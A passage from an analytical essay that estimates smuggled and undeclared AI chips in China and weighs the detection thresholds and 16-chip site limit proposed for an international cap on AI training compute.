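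The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, partly because the estimated detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are 25 and 33 per cent. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate starts from sellers inside China. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 businesses offering restricted chips. The researchers multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips. They added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

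The two medians are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because, according to Epoch AI, some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging the two estimates also produced a narrower interval than either had alone, which is fully justified only if their errors are independent. The share of smuggling that comes to light is especially uncertain. The report considers values from 10 to 80 per cent, and the total based on criminal cases and press investigations would be eight times larger at 10 per cent than at 80.

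ChinaTalk's estimate was lower, at 452,000, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both projects built on the same earlier CNAS estimate for 2024, so ChinaTalk's figure is not an independent check. News of a single prosecution, the Supermicro case, also raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

Smuggled chips could still be accounted for under an agreement, since selling them is legal within China and the Chinese government could declare them if it joined. The chips also went to many different buyers at first. One seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another mentioned a single order of 2,000. A government planning a covert run would therefore have to collect chips from many owners, although a single order of 2,000 H100s would match the low estimate for a 10²⁶ FLOP cap.

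The 660,000 shouldn't be added to Koopmanschap and Barten's million either, because many of the smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million with small or unknown owners. Epoch AI's total for Chinese owners excludes smuggled chips, but the manufacturers still recorded selling them.

Megaspeed's case shows that an inventory can be incomplete even when the buyer is known. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips is equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, more than five times the low estimate for a 10²⁷ FLOP cap. The missing chips may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone to China, but inspectors under an agreement would still need to account for them.

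### If inspectors find 98.5 per cent

AI Futures Project estimates in Plan A that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, put about 99 per cent of relevant computing capacity in large data centres that governments could declare. Their figure describes where the capacity is, whereas the 98.5 per cent is a forecast of how many chips inspectors would find.

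If inspectors found 98.5 per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 303,000 would remain. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year, so 303,000 in one cluster would do

303,000 × 1.25 × 10²² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

That is nearly four runs at the highest proposed cap. Under the low estimate's assumptions, the same chips would do 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in two years. Under the high estimate's assumptions, they would do 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, which still exceeds every proposed cap except 10²⁷. Inspectors would have to find 99.9 per cent of the chips to bring the number still missing down to 20,000.

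No single state would hold all 303,000. Going by ChinaTalk's figures, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China, not counting those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of these, they would miss about 27,000, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run on the low estimate but not on the middle one. The five large US companies own more than 14 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is over 210,000. A tolerance set as a percentage of each country's stock would therefore allow the United States far more missing chips than China. If the cap applies equally to both, it makes more sense to allow each state the same number.

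The 98.5 per cent may also be harder to achieve in China than elsewhere. According to ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the chips inside the country, and Epoch AI puts them at roughly a third of China's total. To reach 98.5 per cent, inspectors would have to find nearly all of them or persuade the Chinese government to declare them.

Plan A can tolerate more undeclared chips because it only has to stop a covert project from overtaking the declared ones, whose computing capacity keeps growing. In the discussion after AI Futures Project released the scenario, a team member argued that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A. If those GPUs were H100s, they could do about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The same project might matter under an agreement that dismantled the chip industry, because the rest of the world would have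 much less computing capacity to stay ahead of it. A share of the world's stock is therefore a reasonable measure for Plan A, but an agreement with a training cap needs an absolute number.

### Is a limit of 16 chips too strict?

Scher and colleagues propose a much smaller number for individual sites. Their draft treaty would require monitoring at any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies.

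One reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to do that much work, far longer than any agreement is likely to last. The reader argued that existing runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the limit only had to keep small clusters from matching them for about 50 years. Even if training methods became ten times as efficient, that would permit 64 H100s.

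The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a training run 500 times the treaty's cap. One of the people who drafted the treaty replied that the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and that the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed. With both changes, the time falls from 1,981 years to about two years. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach the cap in six months.

The 16-chip limit is therefore close to the low estimate of 20 H100s for the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. If the parties chose a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP instead, 16,000 H100s would take the same two years to reach it. Disagreement over the limit is mostly about how much training is dangerous, and someone who thinks 10²⁴ FLOP is harmless has good reason to find the limit excessive.

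Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory to train the largest models, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can use a smaller one. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have about 91 billion parameters, which take up 182 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Training needs several times that much memory, and the 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes in total, so the fit would be tight. A developer could reduce the memory needed by training a smaller model on more data.

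The reader's allowance for better methods may also be too small. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual improvement, which would make methods ten times as efficient in about two years. Rahman assumes 50 per cent a year under an agreement, and even at that rate a tenfold gain would take less than six years. An allowance meant to last 50 years would have to be far larger, unless the agreement almost stopped research into training methods.

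A stronger criticism is that a limit on each site does not limit the total. Thirteen sites with 16 H100s each would have 208 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two years if splitting the run across sites did not slow it down. Rahman's scenario for a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs only two such sites. Chips at small unmonitored sites may be legal, but if inspectors don't know who owns them, a state could use them just as it could use missing ones. If 0.1% of the world's stock were at such sites, they would hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the low estimate allows for a 10²⁷ FLOP cap. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring owners to register small clusters, without monitoring their use.

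The limit also does little to protect the draft's separate rule on post-training. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take about ten weeks to reach the 10²³ FLOP allowed for further training of an existing model.
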